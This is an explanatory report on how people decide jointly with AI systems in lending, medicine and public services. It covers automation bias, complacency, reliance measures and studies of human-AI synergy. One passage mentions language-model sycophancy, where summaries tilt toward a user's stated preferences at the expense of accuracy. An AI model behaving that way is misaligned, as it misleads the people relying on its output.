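# Human readiness for making decisions jointly with AI at work, in leadership and in institutions

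## What is shared decision-making with AI, and what does readiness for it require?

In shared decision-making with AI, the outcome depends on both an AI system's output and a person's judgement, whoever has the final say. The system recommends, ranks or acts, and the person accepts, corrects or supervises. Banks use it for lending, hospitals for diagnosis, employers for hiring, and courts and public offices for assessing risk and need. Readiness means having the skills, information, time, authority and fallback arrangements that let people improve joint decisions and catch errors in them.

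In medicine, "shared decision-making" has an older meaning. *AI and shared decision-making* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual definition, in which clinicians and patients share the best available evidence and clinicians help patients work out what they prefer. "Joint decision" is therefore the safer term for a decision that a person makes with a machine. A doctor may well make a joint decision with the software that reads a scan, then a shared decision with the patient about treatment.

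A credit officer at a bank, for example, may be deciding whether to lend to a small firm. Before she opens the file, her screen shows a high risk score, which is a reason to refuse the loan. She reads the accounts, perhaps talks to the owner, and decides. If she lends despite the score, she has overridden the system, which means she has replaced its recommendation with a different decision.

Some lenders work roughly like this. *The Value of Man in AI Man* describes a small-business lender where an AI model recommends whether to approve a loan, how much to lend, at what rate and for how long. A loan officer then holds a short online interview with the borrower and the colleague handling the application, and makes the final decision. The model supplies an amount, rate and term even when it recommends refusal, so an officer who overrides the refusal can still see its suggested terms.

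### From advice to delegation

The bank could divide the work quite differently with the same model. The table lists possible divisions, from the smallest machine share of the work to the largest.

| Arrangement | What the system does | What the credit officer does |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser on request | Scores a firm only when the officer asks | Reads the file, and may never ask |
| Recommendation by default | Shows a score with every application | Reads the file with the score already in view |
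| Filtering and ranking | Sorts the applications and drops some from the queue | Chooses among those that remain |
| Human in the loop | Prepares a complete decision | Must approve each decision before it takes effect |
| Human on the loop | Grants and refuses loans by itself | Monitors, and can intervene |
| Full delegation | Grants and refuses loans by itself | Takes no part in individual loans |

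The order is rough. For example, a bank can require an officer's approval for every loan that passes a filter, but she has no say over the loans the filter removes.

Scales of this kind are much older than current AI. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely operating undersea equipment. More recently, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels for AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out a sequence of actions as well as answer questions. Each level is defined by the user's remaining role. An operator directs the work, a collaborator shares it, and a consultant gives feedback while the agent leads. An approver steps in only when the agent is blocked or needs a signature, and an observer can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

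Authors use the same labels for different things. In a scale by Morris and colleagues, also set out in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the "consultant" is the AI, which helps only when a person invokes it. Feng and colleagues use the term for the person, when the agent is already in charge of the plan. "Human in the loop" also varies in meaning. Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, in *Humans in the loop*, apply it to any automated system designed to include human oversight or collaboration at strategic points, which would cover most of the table. The narrower sense, that a person approves each decision before it takes effect, is more useful because one can check whether that happens.

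Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, so a very capable agent can still be required to ask before every step. A randomised field experiment by Costello, Down and Mehta supports this. It involved 428 lenders who used a machine-generated credit score as a major input. Some could add their own discretion to the model's result, while the rest relied mainly on the score. Both groups used the same technology, so the difference in the human role came from a choice about procedure. A bank that finds its officers unready for one arrangement can therefore choose another without waiting for a better model.

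### Formal authority and actual influence

An officer in the loop keeps her formal authority, since no loan goes out without her approval, but her influence depends on what the system did earlier. Tony Bader, a technology executive, points out in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) that a system may already have ranked the options, summarised the evidence and set one answer as the default before a person approves anything. Challenging that answer takes extra work, usually close to a deadline. If the model moves forty of a hundred applications into a "decline" folder that nobody opens, the officer decides only the other sixty.

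Bader's argument includes no measurements, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, has collected cases. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers still decided between custody and rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the tool. Some scholars call this "quasi-automation", and the EDPS recommends that organisations treat a system as if it ran by itself wherever staff rely on it heavily. Similarly, *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), explains that under European data protection law, a person who routinely applies automatic profiles without influencing the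 result does not make the decision a human one.

Police officers who used a good tool sensibly would follow it most of the time, so frequent agreement alone doesn't show deference. To tell deference from sensible use, one has to know when the tool was right and what the officers would have done without it.

### Reliance, trust and error

Appropriate reliance means accepting AI output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance is accepting wrong output, and under-reliance is rejecting right output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines overreliance more broadly, to include handing a decision to an AI system when delegation is inappropriate.

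Overreliance leads to two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is acting on a wrong recommendation, as when the officer refuses a sound firm because its score is wrongly high. An error of omission is overlooking a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a low score leads her to miss that the firm has just lost its main customer. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes the clinical equivalents, in which a doctor avoids a suitable medicine because of an inappropriate alert or prescribes a harmful one because no alert appeared.

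Under-reliance on AI often stems from past experience with it. *Deciding with the machine*, an article on nursing, describes a hypothetical ward nurse who receives the third sepsis alert of the night for a patient who seems stable. After weeks of false alarms, she dismisses it by reflex. If the alert is correct, she has rejected good advice for an understandable reason.

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated recommendation more weight than the evidence warrants. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes an older definition by Mosier and colleagues, which describes people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation complacency is monitoring an automated system too little, usually after it has worked well for a while. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, most definitions share three conditions: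 a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some norm requires, and performs worse as a result. The norm is hard to set, because nobody can call an officer complacent without some idea of how many files she should check, and she should hardly have to check every file when a model errs once in ten thousand cases.

Complacency and automation bias overlap, but complacency is about whether the officer looks at the accounts at all, while automation bias is about how much weight she gives the score once she has something to compare it with.

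Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) shows how the two can differ. A person may distrust a system but have to rely on it anyway, as a loan officer with sixty files to review in one afternoon might. People may also follow a system to avoid responsibility for the outcome. A staff survey of trust in the scoring model is therefore weak evidence of what happens to the loans.

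Behaviour is hard to read too when the score comes first. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that nobody can infer reliance when a person's initial decision agrees with the advice, and for our officer there is no initial decision on record. Researchers get round this by having people answer alone, showing them the advice and letting them revise. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two measures that this makes possible. The switch fraction is how often people change their first answer to adopt the advice. The weight of advice applies to numbers:

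weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

An officer who first thinks of an interest rate of 8%, sees a recommendation of 6% and settles on 7% has a weight of advice of 0.5, because she moved halfway to the recommendation. This doesn't show whether she was wise to move. To judge that, researchers need to know the correct answer, and even then they use different measures. Suppose an officer receives wrong advice on 100 files. On 20 of them she would have made the same mistake unaided, and she stays wrong. On the other 80 she starts out right, but she switches to the wrong answer on 10 after seeing the advice. The traditional measure gives an overreliance rate of 30%, because she ended up wrong on 30 files. A newer measure, relative self-reliance, counts only the 80 files on which she started out right. She kept her answer on 70 of them, or 87.5%. Its counterpart,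 relative AI reliance, is how often she switched to the AI's answer when she started out wrong and the advice was right.

In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's advice. Recording an answer first is a form of cognitive forcing, a procedure that makes people think before they accept advice. Much of the evidence on reliance therefore comes from people who had to commit to an answer beforehand, unlike the officer who already has the score on her screen.

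### A score and a fluent answer

A predictive score is a numerical answer to one narrow question, and the bank can compare it with what happened. If the model gives each firm in a group a 10% chance of default, about one in ten should default. The officer can learn from records of these comparisons where the model tends to fail, for instance with seasonal businesses.

A large language model, which generates text, can instead summarise the whole file, recommend refusal and give three paragraphs of reasons. Its answer may be partly right, so "accept" and "reject" describe the officer's response less precisely than they do with a score. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns of subtle errors from hallucination (invented content) and of sycophancy (answers that match the user's stated preferences at the expense of accuracy). For example, an officer who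 mentions that she likes the firm may get a more favourable summary.

*AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that people put less effort into forming an alternative interpretation when an AI gives them a coherent recommendation, and that the recommendation's persuasive form can hide uncertainty. A good summary can also replace reading the file in a way that a bare score can't.

### Readiness at three levels

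There is no single accepted measure of readiness. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure appropriate reliance, which is only one part of it. Of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 13 reported overreliance, 8 underreliance and 10 relative AI reliance. Twenty of the 22 used lay participants or crowd workers. Even an agreed reliance score would not show whether a bank gives its officers the time and authority to act on what they notice.

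How much readiness a joint decision requires depends on what the person is there to achieve. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three goals of oversight, each more demanding than the last. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person identifies inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person corrects the wrong outputs and leaves the right ones alone, so that person and AI together do better than either alone. Human augmentation is less demanding than synergy, since it only requires the person to do better with AI than without it.

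A working definition of readiness can name what must be in place for the individual, the team and the organisation. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment for EU institutions, gives concrete examples for all three.

An individual is ready if she has the domain skill to judge the case herself and knows the system's typical errors. The credit officer must be able to read a cash-flow statement and must know which kinds of firm the model scores inaccurately. Knowing the model's errors is part of AI literacy, which means understanding what an AI system can do, how it fails and how to judge its output. The checklist calls for training on known failure cases and periodic tests of staff working without the system. These tests can reveal deskilling, a decline in unaided ability from relying on a tool.

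A team is ready if its members know who checks what and how they settle disagreements. For decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights, the checklist calls for independent review by more than one person and a documented way to break ties, including ties between a person and a system that reports high confidence. Without a way to break ties, an officer who disputes a high-confidence score has to win the argument anew each time and may reasonably stop trying.

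The organisation has to provide time, authority, monitoring and a fallback. The checklist therefore includes a maximum workload per shift, the right to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal, and a record of every override for later analysis. With a fallback, the bank can still process loans, more slowly, when the model is switched off. Time and authority were missing in Poland's public employment service, where an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories of support between 2014 and 2019. Advisers had the power to override it, but according to the EDPS they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

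The checklist names sensible features, but the EDPS does not claim to have shown that institutions with more of them make better decisions. The EDPS also sees a limit to what readiness can achieve. It considers a system unfit for use if it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, and calls for repairing or withdrawing such a system before hiring more reviewers.

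## Do people and AI decide better together than apart?

People who decide with an AI system usually do better than people who decide without one, a gain called human augmentation. But the pair usually does worse than the better of the two would alone, so human-AI synergy is rare. A bank that only compares loan officers who see a credit score with officers who don't may be pleased with the result even though the score alone would have done better.

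### The average result

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. Many had several conditions or measures, so the analysis included 370 effect sizes.

One experiment might count correctly classified images and another the error in predicted house prices, so the results need a common unit. Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual results spread:

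g = J × (average of first group − average of second group) / pooled standard deviation

J is a correction slightly below 1 that matters only in small samples. Suppose credit officers working alone judge 70% of files correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A g of 0.5 for officers who also see a score would mean they average about 75%. By convention, researchers call 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

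On average, people and AI together performed better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better working by itself (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07).

Most of those experiments used older, predictive AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI only, with almost no overlap in studies. They found much the same pattern in 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, even though generative AI can discuss a case and answer objections. Augmentation had a g of 0.53 (interval 0.45 to 0.61). Only 171 of the effect sizes, from 54 experiments, came with a test of the AI alone, and for these synergy had a g of −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18).

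The fall from −0.23 to −0.35 is weak evidence that human-AI combinations have got worse. The intervals overlap, and when Vaccaro and colleagues dropped eight outlying experiments, the newer figure shrank to −0.20.

### Where combinations gain and lose

Whether people and AI decide better together depends most on which of them is better at the task alone. In the 2024 analysis, the combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study by Cabrera and colleagues, which used the same experimental design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In classifying photographs of birds, people alone were 81% accurate and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate and the AI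 73%, and together they reached 69%, which was better than people alone but worse than the AI alone.

*AutoAnalysis* has the other half of this pattern for generative AI: people gained more from it when it was better than they were.

Synergy also varied by type of task in the 2024 results. Decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, had a synergy g of −0.27. Creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, had a g of 0.19, which was not clearly above zero, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. In the newer data, AI outperformed people mainly on decision tasks, while the two performed about equally well on creation tasks. Some of the apparent effect of task type may therefore be due to how well AI and people perform relative to each other.

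Division of labour looks more promising, but only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate subtasks to people and AI in advance, too few to support a conclusion. In *AutoAnalysis*, experiments with some division of labour showed more augmentation (p = 0.005) and more synergy (p = 0.031). But the researchers tested each characteristic separately and did not correct for the number of tests, so the synergy result is tentative and needs testing in further experiments.

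For both augmentation and synergy, more than 90% of the variation between effect sizes reflects something other than sampling error, such as differences in tasks, people and systems. A hospital therefore cannot expect an effect of −0.35 from its own software. Augmentation was also larger in smaller experiments, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The experiments also don't show what happens to skills or to an organisation's performance over the years.

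AI agents also did nearly all the reviewing for *AutoAnalysis*. They screened 15,495 records, read 2,403 papers and extracted the numbers from the 420 they kept. The three researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. A second agent, built on a different company's model, agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions made after reading the full papers. It found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes extracted from the 30 papers it checked. These results are somewhat reassuring, but Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that different models can make similar mistakes.

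### Why overrides often lower accuracy

Suppose a bank's model recommends approval or refusal on 1,000 applications and is right on 900. A reviewer who accepts every recommendation also gets 900 right. Each time she overrides a wrong recommendation, her total goes up by one, and each time she overrides a right one, it goes down by one, so she beats the model only if more than half of her overrides are right.

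Reviewer A overrides 30 wrong recommendations and 20 right ones, leaving the bank with 910 correct decisions. Reviewer B overrides 60 wrong recommendations and 100 right ones, leaving it with 860. The bank would have made 40 more correct decisions without B, even though she catches twice as many errors as A. A manager who counted only caught errors would mistake her for the better reviewer.

B isn't careless. She overrides 60% of the wrong recommendations and only 11% of the right ones, so she can tell them apart to some extent. Her trouble is that there are nine right recommendations for every wrong one. If the model is right on a share p of the files, a reviewer improves on it only when

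(share of wrong recommendations she overrides) / (share of right recommendations she overrides) > p / (1 − p)

To improve on a model that is right 90% of the time, a reviewer needs a ratio above 9. A's is 13.5 and B's is 5.4. If the model were right on only 600 of the 1,000 files, the ratio would need to exceed 1.5, and B, overriding at the same rates, would raise the number of correct decisions to about 773. If the model were right on 990, the ratio would need to exceed 99, and even A would lower the number to about 971. A reviewer who improves a bank's decisions can therefore make them worse once the bank buys a better model, even though her ability to spot errors hasn't changed.

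The rule that more than half of overrides must be right to improve accuracy holds only for yes/no decisions. A doctor choosing among ten diagnoses may replace the AI's wrong answer with another wrong answer, which doesn't change accuracy. Her overrides improve accuracy if she corrects more answers than she spoils, which can happen even when fewer than half of her overrides are right.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a general version of the rule for yes/no decisions, assuming that any answer the person and the AI agree on becomes the final decision. When the AI is the more accurate of the two, there is synergy if and only if the AI is wrong more often than right in the cases where the final decision follows the person's answer over the AI's. The paper calls this condition "Human Correction". When the person is more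 accurate, there is synergy if and only if she is wrong more often than right in the cases where the final decision follows the AI's answer over hers.

They applied this to seven sets of clinical data. In each, doctors gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The table shows the accuracies, and how often the doctors were right when they kept an answer that differed from the AI's.

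| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together | Times doctors kept their own answer against the AI | Share of these that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 440 | 46% |
| Heart tracing (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 173 | 41% |
| Spinal X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 54 | 83% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 1,059 | 39% |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 686 | 49% |
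| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 839 | 59% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 1,205 | 79% |

Three of the seven showed synergy, the same three with a value above half in the last column. Much of that match follows from arithmetic, so it doesn't test the theory. The table is useful because it shows how often experienced doctors did not get above half.

Counts from Campagner and colleagues suggest that the four failures came mainly from doctors relying too little on the AI. On the knee scans, doctors wrongly kept their own answer 238 times and wrongly gave way to the AI only 21 times. The other three failures show the same imbalance. Campagner and colleagues nevertheless describe all four as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI suppresses human correction. Having to answer first may have made the doctors more attached to their answers. The AI was also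 simulated in all four cases, and doctors might treat a tool they know from daily work differently.

### What a gain requires

Theorists usually call synergy "complementarity". *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) gives a formal version, in which the team's loss (a measure of error) must be lower than that of either the person or the AI alone. This is possible only if the person and the AI make different errors. If the credit officer misjudges every file that the model misjudges, she will agree with its errors and have no reason to intervene.

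Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study how the pattern of errors affects a forecaster who doesn't know how good her AI is. They prove that she can be certain of improving on her own forecasts, on average, if the AI's predictions carry at least some known minimum of signal and its errors don't tend to go in the same direction as hers. To do this, she works out what the AI's prediction would be if it reflected only what she already believes, then adjusts her forecast slightly in the direction in which the actual prediction differs.

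If a person and an AI tend to err in the same direction, working together is guaranteed to improve on the person's own forecasts only when the AI is good enough, and those forecasts are noisy enough, to outweigh the shared error. Byun and Wilder found such shared errors when they compared people with language models on real forecasting and social-science questions. Instructing the models to look for factors that others might have missed reduced the overlap but did not reliably remove it. Their benchmark is also only the person working alone, so even augmentation, meaning doing better than that person, isn't assured under this kind of uncertainty.

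At least one party must also know something that the other doesn't. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, measure what the AI adds as

marginal value of the AI = value of both sources together − value of the person's information alone

where "value" is how much a source could reduce the expected loss if someone used it perfectly. An accurate AI adds nothing if it repeats what the person knows. A weak one can add a great deal, and Amin and colleagues use a very rare disease to show how. Say that one patient in 1,000 has it, and that the doctor's examination and the AI's reading of the records each multiply the odds by 50. Either finding alone leaves the probability at about 5%, too low to justify a risky treatment. If the two findings are independent, together they raise it to about 71%.

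But people don't use information perfectly, so Amin and colleagues subtract a penalty for misuse. They focus on the mistake of treating the AI's advice as new evidence when it partly rests on facts the person has already counted. Suppose one firm in ten defaults, and a record of late payments triples the odds of default. An officer who sees late payments in the accounts should put the risk at 25%. If the model's score is based only on the same late payments, it will also be 25% and give her no new information. If she treats the score as separate evidence, she will triple the odds again and arrive at 50%.

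The effect of this double-counting depends on how much the two sources overlap. With little overlap, people benefit even from a mediocre AI. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes their decisions worse and a stronger one makes them better. With heavy overlap, the pair is never the best choice, and the organisation should use either the person or the AI alone. In all three cases, the model predicts that a sufficiently good AI will eventually do better alone, but it assumes that people keep making the same mistake and don't learn to use the AI better.

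Finally, someone has to recognise whether the person or the AI is right in each case. Campagner and colleagues cite a proof by Peng and colleagues that a rule based only on the overall accuracy of person and AI cannot, in general, produce synergy. Even if the officer knows that the model is right 90% of the time, she needs a clue in the file to recognise when it is wrong, such as a large new contract that the model's data don't include. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. This is plausible and would explain the results for the birds and the hotel reviews, but they did not test it.

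Most of this theory deals with one person and one AI. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) argues that many real decisions involve more parties and that the order in which they contribute can change the result.

### Whether the experiments gave people a fair chance

A formula that combines independent judgements from people and AI does produce synergy, and Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, regard this as well documented. The judgements therefore often contain the useful information, but it is lost when a person has to combine them in her head.

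Berger and colleagues partly blame the experiments. They reviewed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that a typical participant attended one session, had no practice, judged about 30 cases and never learned which answers were correct. Only 10 of the papers included conditions in which people received the correct answer after each case. The typical participant therefore probably had little chance to learn when to trust the system.

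Synergy had an estimated g of 0.12 when people got this feedback and −0.17 when they didn't. Neither estimate was clearly different from zero, and the evidence for a difference between them was tentative. The evidence was stronger among experiments in which the AI also explained its advice, where synergy was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. But no experiment varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so the difference may have other causes, and the 0.30 estimate is based on just 24 effect sizes.

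The argument weakens the claim that people are inherently bad partners for AI, but it is less reassuring for organisations that cannot provide the feedback. A bank may wait years to learn whether a loan defaults, and it never learns how a firm it refused would have done. Its loan officers therefore work in conditions more like those in the experiments with discouraging results than those in the experiments with encouraging ones.

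### Physicians with language models

Medicine has some of the best trials of people working with generative AI. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual reference sources. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

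The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The result attracted attention because it implied that the doctors had a tool much better at diagnosis than they were and gained almost nothing from using it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one, and that the trial did not test the proposed explanations, such as poor prompting or doctors' attachment to their first idea. GPT-4 "alone" also had help from researchers, who had refined its instructions, and from clinicians, who had collected the histories and examination findings in the case files.

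Later trials have shown better results for people working with AI. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes one in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in five written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (interval 2.7 to 10.2) and took about two minutes longer per case.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), the closest successor to the Goh trial, used the same cases and scoring. It tested a version of GPT-4 that formed its own assessment, compared it with the clinician's and commented on where they disagreed. The 70 clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave it second. They scored 75% without AI, but that figure comes from the second group's first answers, not from a separate control group. The AI alone scored 90% according to the abstract and 87% according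 to the results section, neither significantly different from the assisted clinicians' scores. The clinicians clearly improved with AI, but the pair did not beat the AI alone. Everett and colleagues also found signs that seeing the clinician's answers first influenced the AI's supposedly independent analysis, which would make its errors less likely to differ from the clinician's.

At least one result looks like synergy. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students worked on three cases. Those with ChatGPT-4o listed the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without it, and they also did better than the model alone. This counts against the idea that only people who are already better than the AI can add to it, though three cases are a narrow basis for any conclusion.

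Written cases leave out much of a doctor's work because someone has already questioned the patient. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with AI suggestions on screen, compared with 62.3% without them. The gain was inconclusive for the diagnosis they ranked first. The comparison favours the AI because the unassisted doctors could not look anything up. At least one author is also affiliated with the tool's maker.

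*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports the largest test, a trial with real patients in 16 Kenyan primary care facilities. In 2025, 103 clinical officers treated 9,691 patients with or without help from a language model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the assisted group and 2.0% in the other. After statistical adjustment, the estimate favoured the assisted group, but the uncertainty interval included no effect. The trial found no safety problem. Failures were so rare that even a useful tool's benefit would be hard to detect in two weeks, but the result is still a reason not to assume that better scores on written cases mean better health.

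Most of the trials with written or simulated cases used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed. Stronger models should help doctors more, but they should also be harder for doctors to improve on, because overriding a more accurate model is more likely to replace a correct answer.

### Reasons beyond average accuracy

One reply is that organizations keep human reviewers for reasons beyond raising the share of correct decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues make part of this case in their 2024 paper. They argue that where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, the sensible comparison is between people with AI and people without it. On average, people with AI do better.

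They also point out that some errors cost far more than others. Suppose that all the overrides in the earlier example turned approvals into refusals. Each bad loan that a reviewer stops saves the bank 50,000 euros, and each sound firm that she turns away costs it 5,000. Reviewer A then saves 1.5 million and loses 100,000, a net gain of 1.4 million. Reviewer B saves 3 million and loses 500,000, a net gain of 2.5 million. B, who lowered accuracy by 40 files, is now the more valuable of the two. With these costs, an override pays off on average if more than one in eleven is right:

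minimum share of right overrides = cost of a wrong override / (cost of a wrong override + gain from a right one)

The same formula can make the condition stricter. If turning away a sound firm cost the bank more than making a bad loan, B would look even worse than she did on accuracy. An organisation therefore has to estimate the cost of each kind of error before it can judge whether its reviewers help. The 100 sound firms that B turns away might estimate those costs differently from the bank.

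A related reason is that a model may do well for years and then fail on many files at once, for instance after a data feed breaks or a new kind of fraud appears. Experiments that average over ordinary cases will mostly miss the value of someone who notices these rare failures and can take over. But this supports involving a person only if there is evidence that she would notice.

Legitimacy and accountability don't depend on accuracy in the same way. An applicant whom the bank refuses may reasonably want somebody who can listen, give reasons and change the decision, and somebody has to answer for the decision if it was wrong. A society might accept a few more errors in return. Involving Reviewer B means 40 fewer correct decisions in every thousand, and the bank should know that before it decides that her involvement is worth it. A reviewer who approves whatever the model recommends doesn't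 reduce accuracy, but she leaves the applicant with nobody who can change the decision.

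## Why do people stop checking a machine that is usually right?

People stop checking a reliable machine because their checks almost never find an error and other work is waiting. Each decision to check less is easy to understand, and some are sensible, but when people check too little, it is called automation complacency.

Suppose a clerk approves payments that an AI system prepares from suppliers' invoices. The system gets 5 payments in 1,000 wrong. In the first weeks she compares every payment with its invoice and catches about four of those five errors, so about 996 of every 1,000 checks turn up nothing. Suppliers are phoning about late payments and her manager wants the month's accounts, so she starts to check only one payment in ten.

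Now she finds one error in every 2,500 payments. The system has not improved, but it looks ten times better unless she remembers to divide the errors she found by the number of payments she checked. She rarely learns of the errors she misses, because suppliers seldom report being overpaid. So she checks even less. Then a large supplier changes the layout of its invoices, the system starts to misread them, and the clerk, who has hardly opened an invoice for months, approves the payments.

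### Bainbridge's impossible task

The problem is much older than AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described it in process plants, where operators monitor automatic controls and take over when something goes wrong. Designers automate a plant because they think the operator is unreliable, then ask the same operator to make sure the automation works.

Bainbridge gave two reasons why people fail to monitor automatic controls. Studies of vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Operators also stop monitoring the controls effectively once they have worked acceptably for a long time. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem either, because people can write down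 numbers without noticing what they are.

Even an attentive operator may be unable to judge whether the computer is right. Bainbridge asked whose decision should count when the two disagree, if the plant uses the computer because human judgement isn't good enough. She called the operator's task impossible. A credit reviewer faces a version of the same problem whenever she considers overriding an accurate model.

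Long periods of automation don't make every operator passive. Bainbridge knew of one plant where the operators on the night shift switched to manual control unless management was present.

### Experiments in the flight simulator

Bainbridge argued from cases and other people's studies. Ten years later, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first direct experimental evidence of complacency. The 40 participants used a simple flight simulator on a personal computer. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched the plane's systems for malfunctions, and they had to step in when the routine missed one. The routine caught the same share of malfunctions throughout for some participants, while for others the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

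After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were much worse at noticing its failures, but only when they also had other tasks to do. When they had only the monitoring to do, they noticed failures very efficiently, whichever routine they had.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in more detail an experiment of the same design with 24 adults. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. The more reliable automated routine detected 14, leaving two for the participant to find, and the less reliable one detected 9, leaving seven. People whose routine varied in reliability were soon detecting more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while those whose routine stayed constant continued to detect few. When the researchers switched the automation off for the final 20 minutes, the people used to constant reliability improved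 but did not catch up with the others.

When the machine's reliability stayed constant, people's monitoring did not differ significantly between high and low reliability. They seem to have grown used even to a machine that missed seven of every 16 malfunctions, as long as that rate didn't change. But the experiment had only 24 people across four conditions and could easily have overlooked a real difference, so it is weak evidence that reliability itself doesn't matter. The researchers had also told everyone to focus on tracking and fuel, so people neglected the machine partly because they were following instructions. A firm that buys software to free its clerks for other work gives them much the same instruction.

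Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick then asked whether people would have missed the same problems without automation. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes their experiment, published in 1999. Eighty students flew a simulator, half of them with a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told the students with the aid that it was highly reliable but could be wrong, and that the gauges were always right.

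Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six more. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events (errors of omission), compared with 3% for students who had only the gauges. Errors of commission were more common, with students following about 65% of the wrong instructions even though the gauges contradicted them.

But students with the aid also did better overall. In *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, they responded correctly to an average of 88.7 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it. They responded correctly to about 11 more events when the aid was right and about 6 fewer when it was wrong. Someone who always obeyed the aid would have scored 88. In an aircraft, though, one missed warning can matter more than many routine responses.

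### Experts, partners and practice

Professionals can trust a machine too much, just as students can. According to Aviation Today, the researchers also showed trained pilots a false engine-fire message during simulated flights, and virtually all of them shut down the engine. The pilots had heard before the flight that five other indicators could confirm a fire, and they said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to justify a shutdown.

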